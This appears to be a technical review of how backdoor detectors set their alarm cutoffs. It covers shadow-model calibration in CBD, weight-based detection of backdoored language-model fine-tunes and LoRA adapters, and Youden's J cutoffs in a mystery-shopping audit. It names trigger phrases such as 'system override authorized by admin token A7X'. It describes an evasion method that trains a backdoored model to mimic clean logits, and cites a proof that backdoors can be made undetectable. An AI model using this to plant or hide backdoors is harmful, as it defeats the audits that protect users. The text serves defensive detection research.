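The defender in CBD has a small set of clean images but neither the suspect model's training data nor an accurate clean model. The defender trains "shadow models" on these images, using the suspect model's architecture. The experiments used 5,000 images and 100 shadow models for each of GTSRB, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and 10,000 images and 50 shadow models for TinyImageNet.

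The clean models used as benign test cases were trained on four to eight times as many images as the shadow models, so the two groups were not exchangeable. Poor training tends to raise the local dominant probability. Xiang, Xiong and Li prove a version of this for two classes, where the expected local dominant probability grows as the decision boundary moves further from the best one. High values on the shadow models raise the cutoff, which makes the test conservative.

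To compensate, CBD can treat the m highest calibration scores as outliers. If c is the number of shadow models that score below the suspect, the adjusted p-value is

q = 1 − (1 + min(c, N − m)) / (N − m + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm if q is at most α. This makes the test more liberal.

Even with m = 0, the formula reduces to (N − c)/(N + 1), which is lower than the standard p-value by 1/(N + 1). A suspect that outscores every shadow model therefore gets a p-value of zero, which is not valid because a clean suspect has a 1/(N + 1) chance of outscoring them all. The practical effect is small when N = 100 and α = 0.05. CBD then flags a suspect when at most five shadow models score as high, rather than at most four, and the false detection rate under exchangeability is 6/101, or 5.9%.

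The effect is much larger with m = 20, since q is zero for any suspect that outscores at least 80 of the 100 shadow models. Under exchangeability, 21/101 or 20.8% of clean suspects would score that high. A stricter α cannot prevent these false alarms, because zero is below any positive α. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 would reduce the false detection rate only from 24.8% to 20.8%.

For a fixed set of shadow models, discarding m scores also only moves the cutoff, which changing the significance level α can do as well. With m = 20 and α = 0.05, CBD flags a suspect that outscores at least 76 shadow models. It flags exactly the same suspects with m = 0 and α = 0.24.

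Statisticians have studied the same step in a slightly different problem, where the calibration set contains some real outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, tested it on six image datasets with a target false-positive rate of 1%. When outliers made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the calibration set, the standard test was conservative, with actual rates of 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. Removing the same share of highest-scoring points raised the rates to 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6%. The cutoff was then too low because some of the removed points were ordinary ones with high scores. Bashari and colleagues instead check the highest-scoring points by hand and remove only the real outliers. CBD has no equivalent check, because all its shadow models are clean.

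*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) explains that a good filter removes bad calibration points without changing the distribution of scores among good ones. CBD filters on the same score it tests, which changes that distribution as much as removing that many points can. Under Wang's bound, if the shadow models already matched real clean models, removing the top fifth of scores would add up to 20 percentage points to the false detection rate.

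### The bound on false detections

Theorem 4.2 of the CBD paper bounds the false detection rate for a given calibration set. It assumes that the shadow scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. It also assumes that this distribution dominates that of real clean models, meaning that a shadow model is at least as likely as a real clean model to exceed any given cutoff. Dominance is weaker than exchangeability, which would require the two distributions to be equal.

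Let l be α(N − m + 1) rounded down. The detector raises an alarm when the suspect's score exceeds the (N − m − l)-th lowest shadow model score. The share of the shadow distribution above this cutoff varies with which shadow models the defender happened to train, and it follows a Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l) distribution. Under dominance, real clean models exceed the cutoff no more often than shadow models do, so the false detection rate is no more likely than this Beta variable to exceed any given value.

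For N = 100 and α = 0.05:

- With m = 0, l is 5.05 rounded down, or 5. The bound is Beta(6, 95), with mean 6/101 = 5.9%.
- With m = 20, l is 4.05 rounded down, or 4. The bound is Beta(25, 76), with mean 25/101 = 24.8%.

The bound also varies by chance from one calibration set to another. One set in twenty gives a value above 10.2% in the first case and above about 32% in the second. Using more shadow models reduces this variation but does not bring the mean in the second case back to 5%. If the share β of discarded scores stays fixed as N grows, the bound approaches α + (1 − α)β, which is 24% for β = 0.2.

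Xiang, Xiong and Li checked the theorem on 300 GTSRB shadow models, repeatedly using some for calibration and treating the rest as suspects. The false detection rates stayed within the bound, but both groups came from the same distribution, so dominance held automatically and the experiment could only confirm the mathematics. The evidence for dominance is a separate comparison of score distributions on the four datasets, where the shadow models scored higher than the clean test models.

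Dominance could fail if honest training made a model unusually sensitive to noise. Unbalanced training data, which caused false alarms for MM-BD, seem less of a problem. Twenty clean SVHN models trained with extra images of one class had a mean score of 0.429, compared with 0.445 for 20 models trained on balanced data. With 20 models per group, these results are still compatible with imbalance raising the mean score by up to about 0.06, or half a standard deviation.

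### Measured error rates

The main experiment used 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each dataset, with α = 0.05. The triggers were faint random patterns that worked on at least 90% of images. A detection counted only if CBD also identified the right target class.

| Dataset | Shadow models | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| SVHN | 100 | 0% | 100% |
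| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 6% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet | 50 | 10% | 72% |

The results for the first three datasets used m = 20, for which exchangeable shadow models would give an average false detection rate of 24.8%. The observed rates are far lower because the shadow models' high scores offset most or all of the effect of discarding the top fifth. However, these results use the noise and m settings that gave the most guaranteed detections on the test models, and a defender has to choose the settings without such models. The counts are also small, so the 5 false alarms in 50 on TinyImageNet are compatible with a true rate of up to 20%.

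Xiang, Xiong and Li kept α at 0.05 but varied m. Since m and α control the same cutoff, these tests also show the effect of other significance levels. The next table comes from an experiment with three common triggers: a small patch, a chessboard pattern and a blended noise image. The defender chose the noise using only the shadow models. The second column gives the significance level at which the test with m = 0 would flag the same models.

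| m | Equivalent α with m = 0 | Mean of the bound | GTSRB and SVHN: clean flagged | CIFAR-10: clean flagged | Backdoored found, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 14.9% | 0% | 20% | 86.1% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 24.8% | 0% | 25% | 88.9% |

On GTSRB and SVHN, a more liberal cutoff caught more backdoors and added no false detections. On CIFAR-10, discarding ten scores raised the detection rate for patch triggers from 50% to 75%, but raised false detections from 0% to 20%. Discarding another ten did not increase the detection rate for patch triggers and raised false detections to 25%.

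The CIFAR-10 rates are close to what exchangeable shadow models would produce, so the adjustment may have had little conservatism to correct. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that only about 20 clean models were tested, and 5 false alarms in 20 are compatible with a wide range of true rates. Still, the test models in this experiment were trained on the full training set, which by the paper's reasoning should have made false alarms rarer than the 6% in the main experiment. The two experiments may also have used different amounts of noise, which affects the false detection rate, as m does.

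Using fewer shadow models had little effect on average. With a fifth of the scores discarded, CBD flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 models whether it used 10, 25, 50 or 100 shadow models. The mean bound also barely changes, from 27% with ten shadow models to 25% with a hundred. But with ten, one calibration set in twenty gives a bound above 51%, compared with 32% with a hundred.

Training the shadow models on less data had a much larger effect. When each of 100 shadow models had 100 images per class, false detections on CIFAR-10 fell from 25% to 0% at m = 20, and detection of patch triggers fell from 75% to 35%. Discarding 40 scores instead of 20 raised detection to 60% and false detections to 5%. The mean of the bound at m = 40 is 43.6%, so the two shifts nearly cancelled here.

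The right value of m therefore depends on how much higher the shadow models score than real clean models, which the defender cannot measure without real clean models. Xiang, Xiong and Li suggest counting the shadow scores that lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the median, with the standard deviation estimated from the MAD, as in Neural Cleanse. This rule would discard 16% of the scores on GTSRB, 3% on SVHN, 1% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it would have kept the mean of the bound at 6.9%. But the rule depends only on the shape of the shadow distribution. If all shadow models scored too high by the same amount, it would count no more outliers than before, and the test would remain just as conservative.

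### Backdoors that the cutoff guarantees to catch

CBD also states which backdoors it is certain to detect, and this guarantee depends on the cutoff. Let S be the cutoff score and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let Δ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the test images, measured by the L2 norm. Finally, let π be the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the model still assigns to the target class. Detection is certain if

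Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 1.14, the value chosen for CIFAR-10, and π = 0.95, a cutoff of 0.7 guarantees detection of triggers smaller than 1.28. A cutoff of 0.5 extends this to 1.88.

Loosening the cutoff to flag more models always extends the guarantee, and a detector that flagged every model would be guaranteed to catch every backdoor. Xiang, Xiong and Li therefore insist that the guarantee is meaningful only with a bound on false detections. In the main experiment, it covered 98% of the backdoors on GTSRB, 84% on SVHN, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet. The guarantee does not mean that a model that passes is clean, because the defender does not know the size or robustness of any trigger that might be present. The method cannot detect WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly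 differently, because WaNet's triggers do not survive noise.

### Why screen a model if clean ones are available?

A defender with accurate clean models could use one of them instead of the suspect. Xiang, Xiong and Li raise and accept this objection, so they define the problem as one where the defender has no access to accurate clean classifiers for the same task. They answer that shadow models need not be accurate. A few thousand images are too few to train a good replacement for the suspect, but enough to train models whose scores can set a cutoff.

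Calibration weakens as the shadow models become less accurate, because they resemble a clean suspect model less and the false detection rate depends more on an adjustment that the defender cannot check. More accurate shadow models would make the ranking more reliable, but they would also make it easier to replace the suspect with one of them.

The objection is weaker for an inspector who will never use the model. In their slides, Xiang, Xiong and Li mention a third party, such as a government official, who has to judge someone else's model. Such an inspector can also reuse the shadow models for every suspect model with the same task and architecture, so each inspection takes less work on average.

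Training the shadow models may still take too much compute. On one graphics card, a CIFAR-10 shadow model took 31 seconds to train, so a hundred took under an hour. A TinyImageNet model took 41 minutes, and fifty of them took about 34 hours. *DeBackdoor* (2025) excludes detectors that rely on reference models because it assumes a developer with a few clean samples and no examples of clean or backdoored models. CBD can work from clean samples alone, but only if the developer knows the suspect model's architecture and has enough compute to train it many times.

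## The highest clean score as the cutoff for fine-tuned language models

Training a hundred clean models for each screen is practical for small image classifiers but takes a lot of compute for language models. Some detectors for fine-tuned language models therefore use only a handful of clean models and set the cutoff at the highest clean score. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* caught every backdoor in the paper's tests this way. With n clean models, the expected false detection rate is 1/(n + 1), or 50% with a single clean model. In other work from 2026, a cutoff set for a model with 1.5 billion parameters was useless for one with 7 billion.

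### A z-score for every token

The detector looks for signs that fine-tuning made a model unusually sensitive to one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The test models answer questions about capital cities. In a backdoored model, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The defender needs several clean fine-tunes of the same base model, but never has to run the suspect. The calculation has four steps:

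1. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model from those of the suspect. The detector does this at ten sites: the attention and feed-forward (MLP) parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.
2. For each token k, take the vector x(k) that represents it at that layer in the base model. Multiply x(k) by each matrix of weight differences and average the lengths of the results. This gives the token's salience, σ(k).
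3. Compute the same number for every pair of clean models, and find its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The token's z-score is (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
4. Take the largest z-score over all tokens and sites as the model's score.

Without step 3, the ranking of tokens mostly reflects the base model. The raw saliences of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

A cutoff based on a normal distribution would be too low for this score. SmolLM2, the main test model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so the score is the largest of about 490,000 z-scores. If these were independent and normally distributed, the largest would typically be about 4.7. But the highest z-score of a clean model averaged 9.3 at the MLP sites of the early layers alone, so a cutoff near 5 would flag nearly every clean model. One likely reason for the high scores is that five clean models form only ten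 pairs, too few to estimate each token's spread reliably.

### What the highest clean score promises

The detector avoids the problem by scoring n additional clean models, which are not used as the reference or in the pairs, and setting the cutoff at their highest score. As in conformal calibration, if a clean suspect is exchangeable with these models, its score exceeds the cutoff with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores.

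This is again an average over calibration sets. For a single set, the false detection rate exceeds q only if all n models come from the lower 1 − q share of the distribution. This happens with probability (1 − q)^n. The last column of the table gives the rate that one defender in twenty would exceed.

| Clean models that set the cutoff | Average false detection rate | Rate exceeded by one defender in twenty |
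|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |

The paper sets its cutoff for Qwen2.5-0.5B using one clean model, so the actual false-alarm rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. The paper reports no false alarms on Qwen, but if it scored no other clean Qwen model, a false alarm was impossible because a model cannot exceed its own score.

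Adding clean models can only raise the cutoff or leave it unchanged. A defender who trains more of them gets fewer false alarms but may miss more backdoors.

### A change of learning rate

The promise fails if the suspect model was trained differently from the clean models. The two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the cutoff, so the detector flagged 2 of 6 clean models. All the earlier tests for false alarms had used a single training recipe.

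The subtraction in step 1 may explain this. Suppose every clean fine-tune changes the base model by a shared amount c plus an individual amount. When the detector subtracts one ordinary fine-tune from another, c cancels out. But if a model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate changes only a quarter as much, three quarters of c remains after the subtraction. Tokens that c affects strongly then get high z-scores even without a backdoor.

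The revised detector rescales each model's changes at each site to the median size among clean models before subtracting. This reduced the false alarms to 0 of 6, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. Rescaling also lowered the score of a backdoored model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 times the cutoff to 11 times, so about half of its apparent margin had come from its learning rate.

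No false alarms in six is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%, and the run's suspects were variants of only four trigger designs. Rescaling also corrects only the size of the changes, while a different training method can alter their direction. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside backdoor detection, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes added to a frozen base model. A classifier for identifying the training objective had an AUC of 1.00 on adapters made with one training method and 0.00 on adapters made with another. An AUC of zero means that the order of the scores had reversed completely, which changing the cutoff cannot correct.

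### Margins over the cutoff

A backdoored model's margin is its score divided by the cutoff. A model with a margin of 2 stays flagged until the cutoff doubles, so the lowest margin in a test shows how far the cutoff could rise before the detector missed a backdoor.

| Base model | Lowest margin | Highest margin | Rise in the cutoff before the first miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 2.2 | 12.3 | 120% |
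| GPT-2-medium | 1.96 | 6.95 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.34 | 4.52 | 34% |

The highest clean score is the lowest cutoff that flags none of the clean models used to set it, because any lower cutoff would flag the model with that score. On SmolLM2, a cutoff 50% higher would catch all the same backdoors and leave room for higher scores from clean models trained with unfamiliar recipes.

The margins are smaller on the two base models that were used less in developing the detector. All the margins also depend on the same clean score, so if that score is unusually low, it inflates every margin. At a single site, the highest z-scores of two clean models differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0. The maximum over ten sites may vary less, but if a second clean Qwen model scored 1.4 times as high as the first, the new cutoff would miss at least one backdoored model.

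Margins measured on known attacks say little about an informed opponent, since an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it.

### Why separate ceilings for each site made things worse

Clean models produce much higher z-scores at some sites than at others. Their highest z-scores ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 across the layers that the paper examined, so noise at one site can exceed a real signal at another. An obvious correction is to divide each z-score by the highest one that a held-out clean model produces at the same site.

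The paper tested this correction on a harder task, in which the token with the highest score had to belong to the trigger phrase. The correction helped against none of nine kinds of attack and hurt against six:

| Backdoored models | Trigger token found without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Attacker leaves the early layers untrained | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
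| Attacker then retrains those layers on clean data | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Different learning rate | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The highest clean score is largest at sites where the trigger's signal is strongest, because both increase with how much fine-tuning changes a site. At MLP sites, the highest clean score averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. Dividing z-scores by these averages can therefore rank an irrelevant token above a trigger token. For example, a trigger token with a z-score of 28 at an early site would score 3.0, while an irrelevant token with a z-score of 11 at a late site would score 3.3.

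The ceilings are also poor estimates. They differ by a factor of two or three between clean models, so dividing by them can reorder the sites by chance. The single cutoff on the overall maximum needs only one such estimate.

### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) applies the same rule to adapters that classify prompts as malicious or benign. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", makes a backdoored adapter label a malicious prompt as benign. Lelle measured the size of the weight change in each of the adapter's 196 parts and used the standard deviation of these sizes as the score. The table gives the scores in units of 10⁻⁵ for two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

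| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 4 clean adapters | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Scores of backdoored adapters | 10.62–11.19 | 5.73–6.42 |
| Caught with a cutoff from the same model size | 30 of 30 | 8 of 19 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The smaller model's cutoff, 10.52, would flag nothing at 7 billion parameters, because every score there is far below it. A new cutoff set from clean 7B adapters matches the scale of these scores but still misses 11 of 19 backdoors. The fall in AUC to 0.65 means the statistic no longer separates backdoored adapters from clean ones well. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and the best caught 9 of the 19 backdoors.

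The perfect result on the smaller model was already fragile. The lowest backdoored score was 1% above the cutoff. On the reported figures, this gap is about a third of the range of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as about an order of magnitude relative to their spread. The cutoff was the highest of four clean scores, so a fifth clean adapter would have a 20% chance of exceeding it, and a slightly higher score would have put the cutoff above some backdoored adapters. Lelle acknowledges that the finding of no false alarms is about "these specific 4 adapters".

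At 7 billion parameters, the random seed for an adapter's training affected the score more than the backdoor did. Adapters with seed 1 scored 5.73 to 6.00 regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on, while those with seed 42 scored 6.23 to 6.42. Poisoning raised the average score by 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores on the smaller model, but by only 0.26 on the larger one. Testing more clean adapters would not help, because it could raise the cutoff but not lower it.

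Weaker backdoors do not explain the result. The 7B group included adapters trained on as few as three poisoned examples, and their triggers rarely worked. But with 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time, and the average score was still 6.13, the same as for clean adapters. On the smaller model, 15 examples produced a trigger that worked only 31% of the time, yet every score was above the cutoff.

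These results come from one 7B model, so we cannot tell whether size or something specific to that model caused the failure. They are consistent with findings from the TrojAI programme, where Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with reference sets and much less well on large, complex ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tested no model above 0.5 billion parameters. It already scores tokens by comparison with several clean fine-tunes, which Lelle suggests as a remedy for the 7B adapters, but nobody has yet shown that this works at that size.

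### Other families and adapter sizes

A cutoff can also fail when the base model stays the same but the adapter's rank changes. The rank of a LoRA adapter limits how many independent directions its weight changes can have. Lelle's cutoff came from adapters of rank 16. At rank 8 it flagged none of the three backdoored adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged all three clean ones. Setting a cutoff for each rank separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly, and the rank is listed in the file that accompanies an adapter.

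On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic had an AUC of only 0.56, but four others separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence because an uninformative statistic has a 1/10 chance of separating two groups of three if either direction counts, so about two of 19 statistics should do so by chance.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, found that the base model affected the weight statistics they measured more than a backdoor did. They trained a separate detector for each of three model families, and a new family would need its own labelled set of adapters.

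### A cutoff on behaviour

Lelle had more success carrying over a cutoff based on the adapters' behavior. The detector puts each of 20 phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the adapter classifies the prompts as benign. The score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average rate. Four clean 1.5B adapters gave a cutoff of 0.025, which caught all 30 backdoored adapters. An earlier hand-set cutoff of 0.10 would have caught only about 80% of them.

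At 7 billion parameters, one clean adapter scored 0.016 and six backdoored ones scored 0.38 to 0.85, at least 15 times the cutoff. On Llama 3.2 1B, the clean adapter scored 0.012 and the three backdoored ones scored 0.17 to 0.60. Unlike the typical size of a weight change, a rate of wrong answers has the same scale in every model.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker because it includes only one clean adapter for each new base model. In a later experiment, another clean adapter for the original 1.5B model scored 0.031, which is above the cutoff. That experiment used about twice as many phrases, which makes a high maximum rate more likely, but we should also expect one false alarm among a few new clean adapters when the cutoff comes from four clean scores.

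The later experiment used a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When the test phrases included neither this trigger nor a close variant, the clean adapter scored 0.029 and the three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031. Any cutoff high enough to avoid flagging the clean adapter would catch at most one of the three backdoored ones.

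## A cutoff chosen from known clean and known backdoored models

A defender with only clean models can estimate how often a cutoff raises false alarms, but not how often it misses backdoors. A defender who also trains backdoored models can estimate both rates and choose a cutoff that balances them. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) do this in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* by maximising Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Using 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, they separated the two groups perfectly in several experiments. When backdoors are rare, maximising J amounts to assuming that a missed backdoor is far worse than a false alarm.

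### An audit by mystery shopping

The auditor is a consumer protection authority checking a company that sells model training. It poses as a customer, supplies the data and training recipe, and receives a finished model. The authority can train the same model itself, but two honest runs never match exactly because random starting weights and numerical details vary, and a dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that variation.

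The backdoors in this study are semantic, meaning the trigger is a kind of ordinary image from outside the task rather than a planted pattern. For example, a provider could train a classifier of animals and vehicles to label fruit and vegetables as "horse".

The authority first trains 14 clean models, which differ only in their random seeds, and 14 backdoored ones. For each backdoored model, it picks a random class and adds images from a random outside category.

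It then measures how differently two models respond to the same images. Berta and colleagues tried five sets of images, five ways of comparing two models' outputs on one image, and four ways of combining the results. The most reliable choice was the standard deviation, over the images, of the cosine distance between the models' logits. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool, and the authority flags the suspect if the score exceeds the cutoff.

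### The cutoff with the largest J

Suppose that a smaller pool has these scores:

- clean: 0.11, 0.13, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.24
- backdoored: 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.38

Only the order of the scores matters for J, so every cutoff between two neighbouring scores gives the same result.

| Cutoff | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.11 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
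| 0.11–0.13 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.13–0.14 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.14–0.17 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.17–0.19 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.19–0.22 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.22–0.24 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.24–0.27 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.27–0.31 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.31–0.38 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.2 |
| above 0.38 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

J is largest for cutoffs between 0.17 and 0.19, and Berta and colleagues take the midpoint, 0.18. If several ranges tie, they use the highest midpoint, which flags the fewest models.

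With so few scores, the choice of cutoff is unstable. If the lowest backdoored score were 0.16 instead of 0.19, three ranges would tie at a J of 0.6, and the rule would set the cutoff at 0.255. The pool's false detection rate would fall from 20% to 0%, and its detection rate from 100% to 60%.

The J of the chosen cutoff is also biased upward, because it is computed on the same models used to choose the cutoff. Even if a score could not distinguish clean from backdoored models, the best cutoff for 14 of each would have an average J of 0.20. Berta and colleagues avoid this bias by leaving out one model at a time, choosing the cutoff from the other 27, and classifying the model they left out.

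### Error rates

With 14 models in each group, each misclassified model lowers J by 1/14, or about 0.07. The table converts the reported values of J into errors. "Adversarial training" means training on images altered to fool the model. The three columns on the right show results when the authority compares models on ordinary test images, on test images altered to fool the models, and on images generated from the suspect. The generated images strongly activate a class but produce internal features unlike those of that class's training images.

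| Models | Test images | Altered images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Imagenette (10 ImageNet classes) | 2 of 28 | 4 of 28 | 3 of 28 |
| Imagenette, adversarial training | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 8 of 28 | 3 of 28 | 6 of 28 |
| VGGFace2 (100 faces) | 7 of 28 | 9 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

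Like accuracy, J doesn't show how many errors are false detections and how many are misses. Two errors could mean 14% false detections and no misses, or 14% misses and no false detections. Neither kind of error was consistently more common across the settings.

Even with no false alarms among 14 clean models, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and the same bound applies to misses. Berta and colleagues also chose the distance measure by comparing all 100 combinations on four pools, including both adversarially trained pools in the table, so those results are somewhat optimistic. Later tests on two other network designs support the choice, since test images again gave no errors in 28.

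DFTND, an older detector in the comparison, has a fixed cutoff of 100. No CIFAR-10 model scored above 14.22, so the detector flagged none of them and its J was zero.

### Suspects that differ from the pool

The authority does not know which outside images a provider might use, so the experiments draw the image category at random for each backdoored model. Attacking all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once made detection easier, with no errors on any of the three kinds of images in the table.

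A provider who knows the method can make detection harder by first training a clean model, then training a backdoored one to reproduce the clean model's logits on ordinary images while learning the backdoor. Berta and colleagues tested this on adversarially trained Imagenette models. They classified 25 clean models and 25 backdoored models, 15 of which were trained this way. The pool they used to classify the models also contained evasive examples.

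| Images used for comparison | J with a pool of 28 | J with a pool of 180 | Errors with a pool of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 0.68 | 0.72 | 7 of 50 |
| Test images | 0.39 | 0.48 | 13 of 50 |

Test images had separated the ordinary models perfectly but did much worse here. A pool more than six times as large raised J only slightly, so most of the remaining errors probably come from overlapping scores rather than a poorly estimated cutoff. In another experiment, cutoffs from a pool without evasive models still worked well against evasive ones when the authority used generated images. These tests left out evasive models whose backdoors worked on less than 25% of the trigger images.

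A provider that trains for fewer epochs to save money, or ignores part of the recipe, can also produce a clean model far enough from the authority's own to cause a false alarm. Berta and colleagues argue that such a false alarm is not necessarily a flaw, since the customer did not get the agreed service.

Building the pool takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model. The authority can reuse the cutoff for other providers as long as the test task stays secret.

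### Fixing the false detection rate first

A defender can instead choose an acceptable false detection rate and take the detection rate that results. In the example with five clean and five backdoored models, a defender who tolerates no false alarms in the pool sets the cutoff at 0.24 and catches three of the five backdoored models. Maximising J catches all five but flags one of the five clean models.

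A pair of normal curves shows the same trade-off without the noise of small samples. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, uses two curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 1.5. If the lower curve describes clean models and the higher one backdoored models, the two rules give:

| Rule | Cutoff | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
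| Maximise J | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 0.55 |
| Allow 5% false detections | 1.645 | 44% | 5% | 0.39 |

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) sets the slope of J to zero to show that J is largest where the two curves cross. Raising the cutoff past that point lowers the detection rate more than the false alarm rate.

Fixing the false detection rate requires only clean models, while the J cutoff also depends on the backdoors in the pool. If these are easy to detect, the cutoff may be too high to catch a subtler one. Suppose the highest clean score is 0.24 and the lowest backdoored score is 0.40. The midpoint rule puts the cutoff at 0.32, so a new backdoored model that scores 0.28 passes even though it scores higher than every clean model in the pool. A cutoff at the highest clean score would catch it, but would also be more likely to flag new clean models with unusually high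 scores.

### The costs that J implies

Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per model is

πM × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − π)A × false detection rate

If πM equals (1 − π)A, this simplifies to πM × (1 − J), and the cutoff with the largest J has the lowest expected cost. Maximising J therefore treats a miss as (1 − π)/π times as costly as a false alarm:

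- 1 time if half of all models have a backdoor
- 9 times if 10% do
- 99 times if 1% do
- 999 times if 0.1% do

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the index for medical tests in 1950 and wrote that it treats both errors as equally undesirable. Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this is true only when half of the people tested have the disease. J does not depend on how common the disease is, so the relative weight it implies for the two errors has to change with prevalence.

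In the five-and-five example, suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor and that a miss and a false alarm each count as a loss of one unit. The J cutoff of 0.18 has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 per model. The stricter cutoff of 0.24 has an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, about a fiftieth as much. If a miss instead counts as 99 units, the stricter cutoff's expected loss rises to 0.396, and the J cutoff is better. The two cutoffs have the same expected loss when a miss counts 49.5 times as much as a false alarm.

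If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 1% of models are backdoored, the cutoff with the fewest expected errors under the normal curves is where the backdoored curve is 99 times as high as the clean one. That cutoff is about 3.8, and it catches only 1% of backdoored models. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think a miss is worse than a false alarm, and should say how much worse.

A ratio of 99 may be reasonable when a flag only leads to a closer inspection. Smits makes a similar case for screening tests whose only consequence is a visit to a doctor. The same ratio is harder to defend if a flag would lead the authority to publicly accuse the provider. Berta and colleagues chose J because it treats the two error rates symmetrically and works with unequal group sizes. They note that an authority could use another criterion instead.

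### The limit on every cutoff

Any yes-or-no rule based on the score flags the models whose scores fall in some set. Its J is the probability that it flags a backdoored model minus the probability that it flags a clean one. The total variation distance between the backdoored and clean score distributions is the largest value of this difference over all possible sets, so no rule based on the score can have a higher J.

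The distance is also one minus the area the two curves share. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) gives this as a general formula for the largest J. Baranovski's normal curves share 45% of their area, so J can be at most 0.55, its value at the crossing point. A single cutoff reaches this limit if higher scores always make a backdoor more likely, but falls short if backdoored models score lower than clean ones, as some models with Tian and colleagues' compression backdoors did.

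A better statistic can increase the distance between the scores of clean and backdoored models, but not beyond the distance between the models themselves, because a score contains no information that the model lacks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in one class of networks a trainer can make the distance between the models so small that no detector can do much better than guessing, even with access to all the weights.

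### Why no detector works against every attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) apply the same limit to training data. In their setting, an attacker replaces a share γ of N training examples with examples from another distribution. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and decides whether the attacker tampered with the data. They measure a detector by the average of its two error rates, which equals (1 − J)/2, so an average error of 10% corresponds to a J of 0.8.

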